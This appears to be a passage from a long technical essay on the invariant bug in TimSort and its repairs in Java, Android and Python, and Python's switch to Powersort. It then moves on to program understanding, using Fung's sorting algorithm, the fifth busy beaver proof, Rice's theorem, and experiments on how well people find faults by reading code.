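The Java code doesn't explain these numbers, but de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, showed where they come from. Consider the stack just after the program has added a run and before it has merged anything. The new run may be as short as a single item, if that is all that was left of the list. The run below it has at least 16 items, the smallest minimum that Java uses. The next one down must be longer than that, so it has at least 17. The one below that must be longer than 16 + 17 = 33, so it has at least 34, and the next must be longer than 17 + 34 = 51, so it has at least 52. With a 0 at the start for the new run, whose length can be anything above 0, this gives the sequence

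*b*₀ = 0, *b*₁ = 16, *b*ᵢ₊₂ = *b*ᵢ₊₁ + *b*ᵢ + 1,

which begins 0, 16, 17, 34, 52, 87, 140, 228, 369, 598.

A list must have more than 0 + 16 + 17 + 34 + 52 = 119 items to fill five places, so a list with fewer than 120 never needs more than four. The first ten terms add up to 1,541 and the first nineteen to 119,150, which gives the other two thresholds in the Java code. Forty runs would take more than 2.9 billion items, and a Java array can't hold more than 2,147,483,647, so 39 places are enough for any list. Java set aside one more place than necessary in every case.

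This arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the invariant holding for every run on the stack, and `mergeCollapse` only checks the top three. Peters's design document extends the invariant to the whole stack "by induction". The reasoning is presumably that the program checked each run when it was among the top three, and nothing relevant has changed since.

In August 2002 another developer, Aahz, wrote in *Sorting* of having "actually understood" Peters's description, and recommended the new sort partly because other people would be able to maintain it. Peters was less sure, and had told Python's developers that "another large mass of difficult code" might become a burden after his death. De Gouw and colleagues quote him as writing that truly understanding the code "essentially requires doing a formal correctness proof". Debian's *listsort.txt* shows that the sentence about induction was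 still in Python 2.7.9, released more than twelve years after Aahz wrote.

### The goal that KeY could not prove

Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, and their colleagues had already proved two simpler Java sorting programs correct. They chose TimSort next because it was more complicated and widely used. Java's maintainers had dealt with an earlier bug report about TimSort and considered the matter closed.

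The team used KeY, a tool for formally verifying Java programs. Someone first has to write a specification for each function, with a precondition and a postcondition, and an invariant for each loop. KeY then goes through the code with symbols in place of actual numbers. When it reaches a test such as `x > y`, it follows both branches, recording that the test is true on one and false on the other. Where one function calls another, KeY uses the second function's specification instead of going through its code. Each path through the program ends in a set of logical statements, called goals, and the function meets its specification if every goal has a proof. KeY finds more than 99 percent of the proof steps automatically, and a person supplies the rest. It still took the team about three person-months to specify and prove most of TimSort's functions, largely because they had to keep revising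 the specifications when proofs failed.

For `mergeCollapse`, they wrote the claim in the comment as a postcondition: when the function finishes, every run on the stack satisfies the invariant. KeY could not prove this goal:

`runLen[stackSize-4] > runLen[stackSize-3] + runLen[stackSize-2]`

KeY had to prove that the fourth run from the top was longer than the next two newer runs together. The proof could rely on two facts. The loop had just checked that the third run from the top was longer than the top two together, and all the runs older than the fourth satisfied the invariant. Neither fact guarantees that the fourth run is long enough. The invariant for an older run only limits how long the runs after it can be.

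A proof can fail even when the program is correct, because the tool may need a hint or the specification may omit something the code guarantees. Here, however, the unproved goal referred to one position on the stack. KeY's proofs also closely follow the paths through the code, so the team could see where in `mergeCollapse` a check was missing. They still had to find out whether a real list could make the goal false.

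### The counterexample

Suppose a list begins with runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 items. They satisfy the invariant, because 120 is greater than 80 + 25, 80 is greater than 25 + 20, and 25 is greater than 20. `mergeCollapse` leaves them alone. The next run has 30 items, so the stack is

120, 80, 25, 20, 30.

The function looks at the last three. Since 25 is not greater than 20 + 30, it has to merge something, and since 25 is less than 30, it merges the 25 with the 20:

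120, 80, 45, 30.

The last three run lengths are now 80, 45 and 30. Since 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and 45 is greater than 30, the loop stops at the line with the comment "Invariant is established". But 120 is not greater than 80 + 45, which is 125.

The program had checked the run of 120 earlier, when the next two runs had 80 and 25 items. The merge then lengthened the run of 25 to 45, and the program never checked the run of 120 again. The induction fails here because a merge can change the runs next to one the program has already checked.

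If the five lengths are *P*, *Q*, *R*, *S* and *T*, oldest first, the problem arises only when the program merges *R* with *S*. The stack then becomes *P*, *Q*, *R* + *S*, *T*. *P* was greater than *Q* + *R*, but now it must be greater than *Q* + *R* + *S*, and it is one place too far down for the loop to check. If the program merges *S* with *T* instead, the stack becomes *P*, *Q*, *R*, *S* + *T*. The condition on *P* is unchanged because the next two runs are still *Q* and *R*. The condition on *Q* has changed, but *Q* is now among the top three, so the loop checks it.

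The five runs total only 275 items. Java's minimum run for a list of that length is 18, so the program would not extend any of them, and exactly these steps would occur. A test that compared the output with the correct order would still pass, because the program merges the four remaining runs at the end and returns a properly sorted list. Four runs also fit easily into the ten places Java reserves for a list of 275. To notice the problem, a tester would have had to inspect the run stack while the program was running and compare it with the comment.

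### The report of 2013

OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, an anonymous bug report from 2013, had already explained that `mergeCollapse` fails to preserve its invariant and identified the same unchecked position, the fourth from the top. It includes a program that makes Java crash by filling all 19 places of the stack. The sender thought this was very unlikely to happen by accident, but that attackers could use it to bring down a service.

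The sender suggested also checking the fourth run, and merging the last two runs whenever the fourth was too short. Another possibility was to make the stack bigger, but the sender cautioned that with the existing code "it is not easy to prove how much space would suffice".

Roger Riggs, an engineer at Oracle, made the stack bigger. In *Please review fix for 8011944*, his colleague Alan Bateman (2013) agreed with the change and asked whether other cases could cause problems. Riggs ran the sender's test with other stack depths and found that the program stayed within the new limit. He said he couldn't find any explanation of how the original stack sizes had been chosen. Bateman had also searched and found nothing, but he approved the change. Riggs (2013) recorded it in *hg* on 26 August. The stack now had 24 places instead of 19 for lists of 1,542 to 119,150 items. The code of `mergeCollapse`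 and the comment above it stayed the same.

The missing explanation would have shown that all four stack sizes come from the sequence 0, 16, 17, 34, 52, which assumes that the invariant holds. The report had just shown that it doesn't, so anyone who knew how the sizes were derived would have had as much reason to doubt the 40 places for longer lists as the 19.

### How the stack runs out

A single run that breaks the invariant does no harm. TimSort crashes only when a list leaves so many short runs unmerged that they fill the stack. De Gouw's team wrote a program that builds such lists and included it in their early 2015 OpenJDK bug report, *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*. The lists contain only zeros and ones. Each run is a row of zeros ending in a single one, and the next zero starts a new run.

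The aim is to build a stack in which every second run, except the newest few, is too short to satisfy the invariant. Putting runs of those lengths into the list is not enough. Suppose the stack holds runs of 137, 78 and 58, and a run of 37 arrives. Since 78 is not greater than 58 + 37, TimSort merges the 58 with the 37, and the stack does not grow.

So the 37 comes from the list as two runs, of 19 and 18 items. Neither causes a merge, because 78 is greater than 58 + 19, and 58 is greater than 19 + 18. Then a run of 20 arrives. It is longer than the 19, so TimSort merges the 19 with the 18, just as it merged the 25 with the 20 in the counterexample. The stack is now 137, 78, 58, 37, 20. The loop confirms that 58 is greater than 37 + 20, which is 57, and stops without checking the 78.

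Working through the team's program by hand for a minimum run of 16 shows how the difference builds up:

| Places below the newest run | Shortest possible run if the invariant holds | Run in the test list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 52 | 58 |
| 6 | 140 | 137 |
| 8 | 369 | 297 |
| 10 | 968 | 613 |
| 12 | 2,536 | 1,245 |

Near the top of the stack, the runs in the test list are slightly longer than the invariant requires. Further down they are too short, because their lengths only about double every two places, while the invariant requires them to grow by a factor of about 2.6 over the same distance. If the invariant held, 41 runs would need more than 4.7 billion items, over twice as many as a Java array can hold. In the test list, the first 40 waiting runs contain about 62 million.

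The full list has 67,108,864 (2²⁶) items. An exact power of two is convenient because Java then uses its smallest minimum run length, 16. The items left after the first 40 waiting runs form one more run, which TimSort tries to put on the stack. Java numbers the stack's 40 places from 0 to 39, so the program stops with an error about position 40.

| Length of the test list | Places it needs | Places Java sets aside |
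|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, or 24 after the 2013 change |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

These figures are for the team's lists, and other lists can be worse. Carine Pivoteau found an error in the team's worst-case analysis, according to another OpenJDK report from 2018.

Android was easier to crash than Java because it still had the old limit of 19 places, so a list of 65,536 items was enough. Kamath (2015), in *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, brought Java's 2013 change into Android only in December 2015. The team calculated that crashing Python, which had 85 places, would take a list of 2⁴⁹ items, about 563 trillion. No Python user could have run into the bug, because a Python list needs at least four bytes per item just to record where the item is, and the most powerful supercomputer of the time had about 2⁵⁰ bytes of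 memory, or two bytes per item. Peters (2015) still wanted the bug fixed, arguing that "a logical error is an error, and will bite us eventually".

The bug made programs crash, but it did not make them sort incorrectly. Each merge combines two neighbouring sorted runs into one longer sorted run, whatever their lengths. After the last item, TimSort merges the waiting runs until only one is left. The invariant affects how many runs are waiting, so when it fails, the program either returns a correctly sorted list or runs out of places to record the waiting runs and returns nothing. De Gouw and colleagues had also meant to prove that the output is always in order, but they put that off after finding the bug. The crash was still serious for a service that sorts data sent in by strangers, because anyone able to submit a long enough list of zeros and ones could try to shut it down.

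## How TimSort was repaired, and what the repairs got wrong, from 2015

De Gouw's team offered two repairs in the bug report they sent to OpenJDK in early 2015. The first adds a condition to `mergeCollapse` so that the invariant holds for every run on the stack. The second raises one number from 40 to 49 so that the stack has room for the extra runs that accumulate when the invariant fails. Python, Lucene and the Haskell version adopted the first repair, and Android adopted a variant of it. Only Java kept the old merging code and enlarged the stack.

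### Checking a fourth run

If *A*, *B* and *C* are again the last three runs and *Z* is the run before *A*, the first repair looks like this in outline:

```
while two or more runs are waiting:
    if there is an A, and A <= B + C,
       or there is a Z, and Z <= A + B:
        if A < C:  merge A with B
        else:      merge B with C
    else if B <= C:
        merge B with C
    else:
        stop
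```

The second line of the first test is new. It checks one more run, which is enough even though the stack can hold dozens. A merge always leaves the combined run in one of the top two places, and every run from the third place down keeps its length. The condition on any run involves only that run and the next two newer ones. For the fifth run from the top, those are the runs in the fifth, fourth and third places, so a merge can't affect the condition. The condition on the fourth run involves the second place, where the length may have changed. A merge can therefore break the invariant only for the top four runs, and the repaired loop doesn't stop until the invariant holds for all of them.

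In the counterexample with runs of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the first merge still leaves 120, 80, 45, 30 on the stack, where the old loop stopped. The new loop continues because 120 is not greater than 80 + 45, and it merges the last two runs to give 120, 80, 75. Since 120 is not greater than 80 + 75, it merges the last two again, which leaves 120, 155. The older run is now shorter than the newer one, so the loop merges them into a single run of 275.

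De Gouw and colleagues used KeY to prove that the repaired Java program never runs out of places, even with one place fewer than Java originally set aside.

Android's programmers put the extra check elsewhere. The invariant can fail further down the stack only after the program merges *A* with *B*, so their version checks the fourth run immediately after that merge, and merges the newest two runs if the fourth is too short. De Gouw's team proved this version correct too, and had to change only one condition in the loop's invariant. They never learned why Android chose a different repair, because the code comment refers to Google's internal issue tracker.

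### The number 49

Lev Priima, an Oracle engineer, prepared the Java change. Roger Riggs, who had enlarged the stack in 2013, approved it but asked whether Priima had considered restoring the invariant instead. In *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824* (2015), Priima replied that he had "just briefly looked at it, w/o evaluating formal proof". He added that Python handled the stack size even more simply, by fixing it at 85 places.

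A third developer, David Holmes, asked where "the new magic number 49" came from and how anyone knew it was big enough. Priima answered that the number was in the paper by de Gouw's team, and that TimSort had passed a test on a list of 2,147,483,644 items, about as long as a Java list can be.

The test was less thorough than it sounds, because its lists came from the same analysis as the number 49. The team had designed them to be the worst possible, and none needed more than 49 places. The test confirmed that 49 places were enough for lists of that kind, but it could not rule out a worse kind.

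De Gouw and colleagues had offered this repair without recommending it. They objected that it treats the symptom and leaves Java with an algorithm that nobody fully understands. "We do not know how to formulate a correct invariant for the original implementation", they wrote. That made the code hard to verify, because a proof about a loop normally relies on its invariant, and the only invariant anyone had written down for this loop was false. Their own argument for 49 was a pen-and-paper analysis of how the merges could proceed, and no proof tool had checked it.

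### Two failures side by side

The analysis depended on a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one. According to the lemma, the invariant never fails for two neighbouring runs. If that were true, at most every second run on the stack could be too short. The team's lists of zeros and ones already produced such a stack, so no other list could produce a much worse one.

The lemma is false. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found this out while studying how fast TimSort is. Their counterexample has nine runs, of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 items, and ignores the minimum run length. The first six runs satisfy the invariant, so Java's program leaves them alone. The rest goes as follows:

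| Step | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| A run of 26 arrives | 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26 |
| 8 is less than 26, so the program merges 8 with 7 | 109, 83, 25, 16, 15, 26 |
| 16 is less than 26, so it merges 16 with 15 | 109, 83, 25, 31, 26 |
| 25 is less than 26, so it merges 25 with 31 | 109, 83, 56, 26 |
| A run of 2 arrives | 109, 83, 56, 26, 2 |
| A run of 27 arrives | 109, 83, 56, 26, 2, 27 |
| 26 is less than 27, so it merges 26 with 2 | 109, 83, 56, 28, 27 |

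After the third merge, the loop stops because 83 is greater than 56 + 26 = 82. By then 109 is already too short, since 83 + 56 = 139. After the last merge, the loop stops because 56 is greater than 28 + 27 = 55. But 83 is not greater than 56 + 28 = 84, so the invariant now fails for the neighbours 109 and 83.

Auger and colleagues traced the mistake to one step in the lemma's proof, which assumed without justification that a length called *C*₁ was greater than another called *C*₂. In their example, *C*₁ is 25 and *C*₂ is 31, the lengths of the two runs that merge into the 56. The assumption is easy to make because an older run is longer than its newer neighbour whenever the program has finished merging. Here the program was in the middle of a series of merges, and had already combined the runs of 16, 8 and 7 into the run of 31.

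The example could not occur in Java as it stands, because Java would extend the shortest runs. Multiplying every length by 16 avoids this. The list then has 4,848 items, for which Java's minimum run length is 19, and the shortest run has 32 items. The merges are the same, because scaling all the lengths equally doesn't change how they, or their sums, compare.

Neighbouring failures of the invariant let the run lengths grow very slowly. The four largest lengths in the final stack are 28, 56, 83 and 109, so each step adds slightly less than the one before. If the invariant held, the last two would be at least 85 and 142. Because the runs are shorter, more of them fit into a list of the same length. Auger and colleagues computed an input that needs 50 places in the stack, one more than Java had, and published a test program that makes Java's sort fail on it.

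They also worked out how much space would be enough. For a list of *n* items, the old merging code never needs more than

3 + log *n* / log Δ places, where Δ = (1 + √7)^(1/5) ≈ 1.295.

For the longest Java list this comes to 86. (The paper first gives a cruder limit of 347, although the formula printed with it gives 1,469.) The exact requirement is therefore somewhere from 50 to 86. Auger and colleagues thought that 86 might be lowered slightly, but proved that no larger value of Δ would work for very long lists. If the invariant holds, 39 places are enough.

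This was the third time that Java's limits had turned out to be wrong:

| Java's limits | Places for 1,542 to 119,150 items | Places for longer lists | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 40 | They assumed that the invariant holds |
| 2013 | 24 | 40 | A list of 67,108,864 items needs 41 places |
| 2015 | 24 | 49 | Auger and colleagues' input needs 50 places |

The people involved were careful, and each limit looked better supported than the last. The 2013 limits had passed the bug reporter's tests at several stack depths. The number 49 came from a published paper by specialists in program verification, who had just found a bug everyone else had missed. But they had verified only the other repair, and their argument for 49 did not use the proof tool.

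### The missing proof of speed

Peters announced in 2002 that TimSort runs in O(*n* log *n*) time, which means that sorting a long list of *n* items takes at most a fixed multiple of *n* log *n* steps, but he gave no proof. As far as Auger and colleagues know, the first proof appeared in a 2015 preprint by three of them, more than ten years after TimSort came into use.

A short stack doesn't guarantee a fast sort, because the order of the merges also matters. A program that merged whenever two runs were waiting would never have more than two runs on its stack. But if every run in the list had two items, the merges would involve 4 items, then 6, then 8, and so on, for a total of about *n*²/4. For a million items that is 250 billion, while *n* log₂ *n* is about 20 million.

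The 2018 proof for the repaired version uses tokens to track the work of merging. Merging two runs uses one token for each item in them. The proof gives every item a few tokens when its run joins the stack, and a few more whenever a merge reduces the number of older runs below it. Auger and colleagues show that the items in the newest runs always have enough tokens for the next merge. They deal separately with some merges that happen just after a long run arrives, whose total work is only proportional to *n*. An item can't collect many tokens unless it starts with many older runs below it, so the proof needs a limit on the number of those runs.

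The invariant makes the run lengths at least double every two places down the stack, so the number of runs below any item grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A more careful version of the argument shows that the merges take at most about 1.5 *n* log₂ *n* steps, plus a number proportional to *n*.

Without the extra check, the doubling fails. In the final stack of the nine-run example, 109 is less than twice 56. Auger and colleagues had to prove a weaker fact for Java's version: each run from the third place down is at least about a fifth as long as all the newer runs combined, excluding the newest. This is enough to show that Java's sort also runs in O(*n* log *n*) time. They describe the proof as "much more technical and difficult than insightful" and put most of it in an appendix. Java's maintainers had chosen the smaller code change in 2015, which left the program much harder to reason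 about.

### Java adopts the first repair

Carine Pivoteau, who co-wrote the paper, reported the new bug to Java's maintainers in 2018, in OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*. She conceded that real data were very unlikely to trigger it, but urged them to change the algorithm this time instead of the stack size. Doug Lea, a computer scientist who maintains parts of Java's library, did so, using the code that de Gouw's team had offered in 2015. The repair went into Java 12 and the update 11.0.1. The anonymous reporter who wrote to OpenJDK in 2013 had already proposed checking the same run.

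In the short review of the change, Paul Sandoz of Oracle said he would have preferred the new condition to list the runs in stack order, so that it would be easier to picture. Lea partly agreed, but kept the order as it was "just for boring consistency with published versions" (Sandoz 2018, *RFR*).

The repaired source file, still under the copyright notice of Oracle (2009), includes thanks to the five members of de Gouw's team and a reference to the paper by Auger and colleagues. The old comment that the invariants "are guaranteed to hold" remains and is now true. The code contains a test for `n < 0` that can never succeed, because the loop executes only when at least two runs are waiting to be merged, and `n` is the number of waiting runs minus two. The same test was in the code from the 2015 bug report. It does no harm, and the function otherwise behaves exactly like the one de Gouw and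 colleagues proved correct.

The stack still has 49 places for long lists. A comment says this is enough in the worst case and cites section 4 of the 2015 paper. But that section analyzes the old merging code and relies on the false lemma. The limit is safe because the invariant now holds and 39 places would be enough. Java 25's source code still includes Oracle's *TimSortStackSize.java*, a test for the crash reported in 2013.

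### Python moves to Powersort

Python had the extra check from version 3.4.4, and nobody has reported a mistake in it. Still, Peters (2018), in *Replace list sorting merge_collapse()?*, called the invariants "uncomfortably subtle" and said that even after the repair it was hard to grasp why the code was always correct. He had spent nearly all his time in 2002 on making the merging itself fast, and the rule for when to merge was the first one he tried that worked well. Researchers had since become interested in that rule, and he hoped to replace it with something simpler.

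Peters's first candidate was a rule by Sam Buss and Alexander Knop that keeps each run at least twice as long as the next newer one. A program can enforce this by checking only the top two runs. Three years later, in the same discussion, Peters (2021) instead chose Powersort, a rule that J. Ian Munro and Sebastian Wild had published in 2018 and that had remained the strongest contender throughout. Python introduced Powersort in version 3.11. PyPy, another widely used version of Python, also adopted it, according to the web page for Munro and Wild's *Nearly-Optimal Mergesorts*.

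Powersort looks at where runs lie in the list as well as how long they are. It gives each boundary between two neighbouring runs a whole number called its *power*. To find it, take the midpoints of the two runs as fractions of the whole list. If one half lies between them, the power is 1. If not, but a quarter or three quarters does, the power is 2. With eighths it is 3, with sixteenths 4, and so on. The runs from the TimSort counterexample, again ignoring the minimum run length, have these powers:

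| Boundary between | Midpoints of the two runs | Fraction between them | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 0.218 and 0.582 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 80 and 25 | 0.582 and 0.773 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 25 and 20 | 0.773 and 0.855 | 13/16 | 4 |
| 20 and 30 | 0.855 and 0.945 | 7/8 | 3 |

When the program finds a new run, it works out the power of the boundary just before it. As long as the previous boundary on the stack has a higher power, the program merges the two runs on either side of that boundary. Then it adds the new run. In the example, the program merges nothing until the run of 30 arrives, because the powers 1, 2 and 4 are rising. The new boundary has power 3, which is lower than 4, so the program merges the 25 with the 20 and then adds the 30. The stack is now 120, 80, 45, 30.

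This is the very stack that broke TimSort's invariant, but Powersort has a different one: the powers must rise from the oldest boundary to the newest. Here they are 1, 2 and 3. In TimSort, a merge changed the length of a run and could spoil a condition that the program had already checked further down. In Powersort, the program works out each power once and never changes it. A merge removes one boundary and leaves the powers of all the others alone, so the step-by-step argument that failed for TimSort works here. (Two equal powers can't end up next to each other on the stack either. Between two such boundaries there is always one with a lower power, and its arrival makes the program merge across the older of the two.)

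The powers are all different whole numbers, and none can be much greater than log₂ *n*, which limits the stack's height. In the notes to his code change, *Switch to Munro & Wild "powersort" merge strategy*, Peters (2021) puts that limit at log₂ *n*, rounded down, plus one. Python now sets aside 64 places for the stack on a 64-bit machine, down from 85.

Peters called the code for the new rule "pretty simple" but its justification "quite involved", since explaining why it produces a nearly optimal order of merges requires the theory of optimal search trees. He expected most users to notice no difference in speed, and noted that the old rule does better on some specially constructed lists.

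The current *listsort.txt*, the design document that Peters began in 2002, still describes Powersort. But since June 2025, Python's sort has chosen its minimum run length with a method devised by Stefan Pochmann. The old method picked one minimum for the whole list. For 32,769 items in random order, that minimum was 33, which typically gave 993 runs, which are hard to merge evenly. Pochmann's method lets the minimum vary slightly from run to run and gives 1,024 runs, all of 32 items except the last, which has 33. The document includes a program that checks the new method's properties for every list length up to two million.

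## What readers miss: short programs and experiments with people

People misread even programs of a few lines in which every instruction is simple, so the complexity of TimSort's merging code may not fully explain its bug.

### A sort that looks backwards

Stanley Fung (2021), in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, gave an example. The items of the list `A` are numbered from 1 to `n`:

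```
for i = 1 to n:
    for j = 1 to n:
        if A[i] < A[j]:
            swap A[i] and A[j]
```

Both loops go through the whole list. Whenever the item at position `i` is smaller than the item at position `j`, the program swaps them. This seems to bring large items to the front, so a reader would probably guess that the program sorts downwards, if it sorts at all. In fact it sorts upwards. Here is what it does to the list 1, 3, 2, leaving out the steps that compare an item with itself:

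| `i` | `j` | Comparison | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 is less than 3, so swap | 3, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 is not less than 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 is less than 3, so swap | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 is not less than 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 is not less than 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 is less than 3, so swap | 1, 2, 3 |

After two of the three passes, the list is back where it started. Someone tracing the program could easily give up at that point. The invariant explains why the third pass works:

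*After pass `i` of the outer loop, the first `i` items are in order, and the item at position `i` is the largest in the whole list.*

The first pass makes this true by moving the largest item to position 1. After that, pass `i + 1` compares the item at position `i + 1` with each of the sorted items in turn. When it reaches the first larger one, it swaps the two, which puts the new item where it belongs and the displaced item at position `i + 1`. The displaced item then swaps with the next sorted item, and so on, until every item larger than the new one has moved up one place and the largest of all is at position `i + 1`. Nothing later in the list can be larger, so the rest of the pass changes nothing.

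Fung found the program by accident while making up sorting programs that were meant to be wrong. He started from exchange sort, a standard program in which `j` starts just after `i`, and made `j` go through the whole list instead. He was shocked that the program still sorted, but in the opposite direction. In exchange sort, `j` always comes after `i`, so the direction of the comparison shows the direction of the sort. In Fung's program, every swap after the first pass happens when `j` comes before `i`, so the same comparison has the opposite effect.

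Exchanging the two `for` lines makes the program sort in descending order, even though the lines look interchangeable. Removing the first pass and all the comparisons that do nothing leaves a slow version of insertion sort, which most programmers would recognize at once.

### A machine with five states

Fung's program puzzles people only until they see the invariant. For some programs, finding a suitable invariant has taken decades.

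A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and it reads one cell at a time. Its next step depends on that cell and on which of a few *states* the machine is in. The following table is a complete program for a machine with five states. The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
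|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

Anyone can follow this with pencil and paper. The first four steps write four 1s in a row, and by the seventh step the machine has gone back and erased two of them. The machine stops if it reads a 0 in state E. This happens on step 47,176,870, but there is no sign in the table of when it will happen, or whether it will.

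Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989 while looking for a *busy beaver*, the longest-running machine among those that have a given number of states and eventually stop. Their machine runs for 47,176,870 steps, about 350 times as many as the winner of a 1983 competition in Dortmund, which stopped after 134,467. In 1990, the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that no one would ever prove that 47,176,870 was the maximum.

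An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables with five states, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses. Without these duplicates, 181,385,789 machines remain. The collaboration had to show that each one either stops by step 47,176,870 or runs forever.

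Running a machine can't show that it will never stop. To prove that, most of the collaboration's methods work by finding a set of situations that the machine starts in, can't leave, and never stops in. Such a set is again an invariant. The methods dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by watching it run.

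The collaborators wrote the whole argument in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Earlier work on busy beavers had relied more on people's judgement. When Brady settled the four-state case in 1983, he examined the last machines by reading long printouts of their behaviour, and reported that he had "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof also confirmed that he was right, but another reader could hardly have checked his conclusion.

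With six states the problem becomes much harder. One machine, called Antihydra, in effect generates a sequence of numbers starting with 8. If a number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2. If it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This is extremely unlikely according to a probability estimate, but whether it ever happens was still an open problem in 2025.

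### What Rice's theorem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were such a method, someone could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses the method to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

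*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. It covers properties that depend only on the results a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

For example, if a method could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly, it could also be used to tell whether any given program stops. You would write a new program that runs the given one, ignores its result, and then sorts a list in the ordinary way. The new program sorts correctly if the given one stops, and otherwise never gets as far as sorting. Turing proved that no method can always tell whether a program stops, so no method can always tell whether a program sorts correctly.

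The theorem allows proofs about particular programs. The invariant above proves that Fung's program sorts every list, and de Gouw and colleagues proved that the repaired TimSort never runs out of room on its stack. The theorem also allows methods that answer correctly for many programs and give no answer for the rest. The busy beaver proof used a series of such methods, and the collaborators handled the remaining programs one by one. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a subtraction, which are usually easy to check.

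For some programs, there may be no proof of whether they stop. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that this can't be proved from those axioms.

Programmers can verify software, although people sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason to think that nobody can. They don't have to deal with every possible program, and can choose to write programs that are easy to prove things about, as Peters did when he replaced TimSort's merging rule with Powersort. Experiments are needed to find out how much people understand of ordinary programs by reading them.

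### Looking for faults

Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 74 people to find the faults in short programs. Thirty-two were professional programmers from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 were advanced students at the University of Maryland. The four programs, none longer than 365 lines, had 34 faults in all. Most were mistakes the programs' developers had made, and the experimenters added others of common kinds. One program, which arranged text into lines and had nine faults, was based on one that Peter Naur wrote in 1969 with the help of correctness proofs.

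Each person worked on three of the programs and used a different technique on each. In *code reading*, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification. They couldn't run the program. In *functional testing*, they chose tests from the specification without seeing the code. In *structural testing*, they chose tests that would execute every statement, then checked the results against the specification.

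The professionals did best by reading. The programs they worked on had an average of just over nine faults:

| Technique | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Most of the professionals had expected functional testing to work best. Among the students, reading was never worse than testing, but it was not clearly better than functional testing. The code had no comments, so readers might do better with well-documented programs. Basili and Selby also note that an earlier experiment found reading worse than testing, though it used a less systematic way of reading.

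Code reading is worth doing, but it missed nearly half the faults. Across all three techniques, the professionals found 49.8 percent of the faults in a program but thought they had found 75.1 percent. Code readers judged their own success best, since those who found more faults tended to give higher estimates. Functional testers' estimates had no detectable relation to how many faults they found.

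Testing also depends on someone noticing that a result is wrong. When people ran the programs, the output contained visible evidence of about two thirds of the faults, but the testers reported only 70 percent of those and overlooked the rest.

One result is relevant to building a large system from small, readable components. Of the 34 faults, 13 were *interface* faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside that part. Code readers found more of these than testers did, but still fewer than half, even in programs with at most nine routines each.

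### Following four lines of code

Finding a fault means comparing a program with its specification. Predicting what a tiny program prints should be much easier, since the reader only has to work through one execution. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues tested this on 73 people. They took 19 confusing-looking patterns from the winning programs in a contest for obscure C code. For each pattern, they wrote several pairs of snippets, averaging four lines each. Both snippets in a pair did the same thing, but only one contained the pattern. Each person wrote down what 84 snippets would print.

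People made significantly more mistakes with 15 of the 19 patterns. The worst was a number with a leading zero. In C, `013` means 13 in base 8, so `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11. The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower than when the code had `11`. Of the 15, the pattern with the smallest effect was `if (4 % 2)`, which relies on C treating a remainder of 0 as false. Writing out the comparison with 0 raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points.

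Another pattern resembles the overflow bug in that the code looks like ordinary algebra. Suppose a C program defines `M1` as `64 - 1` and then calculates `M1 * 2`. C pastes in the text of the definition without adding brackets, so the program calculates `64 - 1 * 2`, which is 62. A reader would expect 63 times 2, which is 126.

In a second experiment, Gopstein and colleagues gave 43 people whole programs from the contest, after tidying up the layout and names. Some people got a version with the confusing patterns and others got a version without them. People were five times as likely to get the output entirely right if the patterns were gone. They still made mistakes, some of which came from rules of C that the researchers hadn't thought of as confusing.

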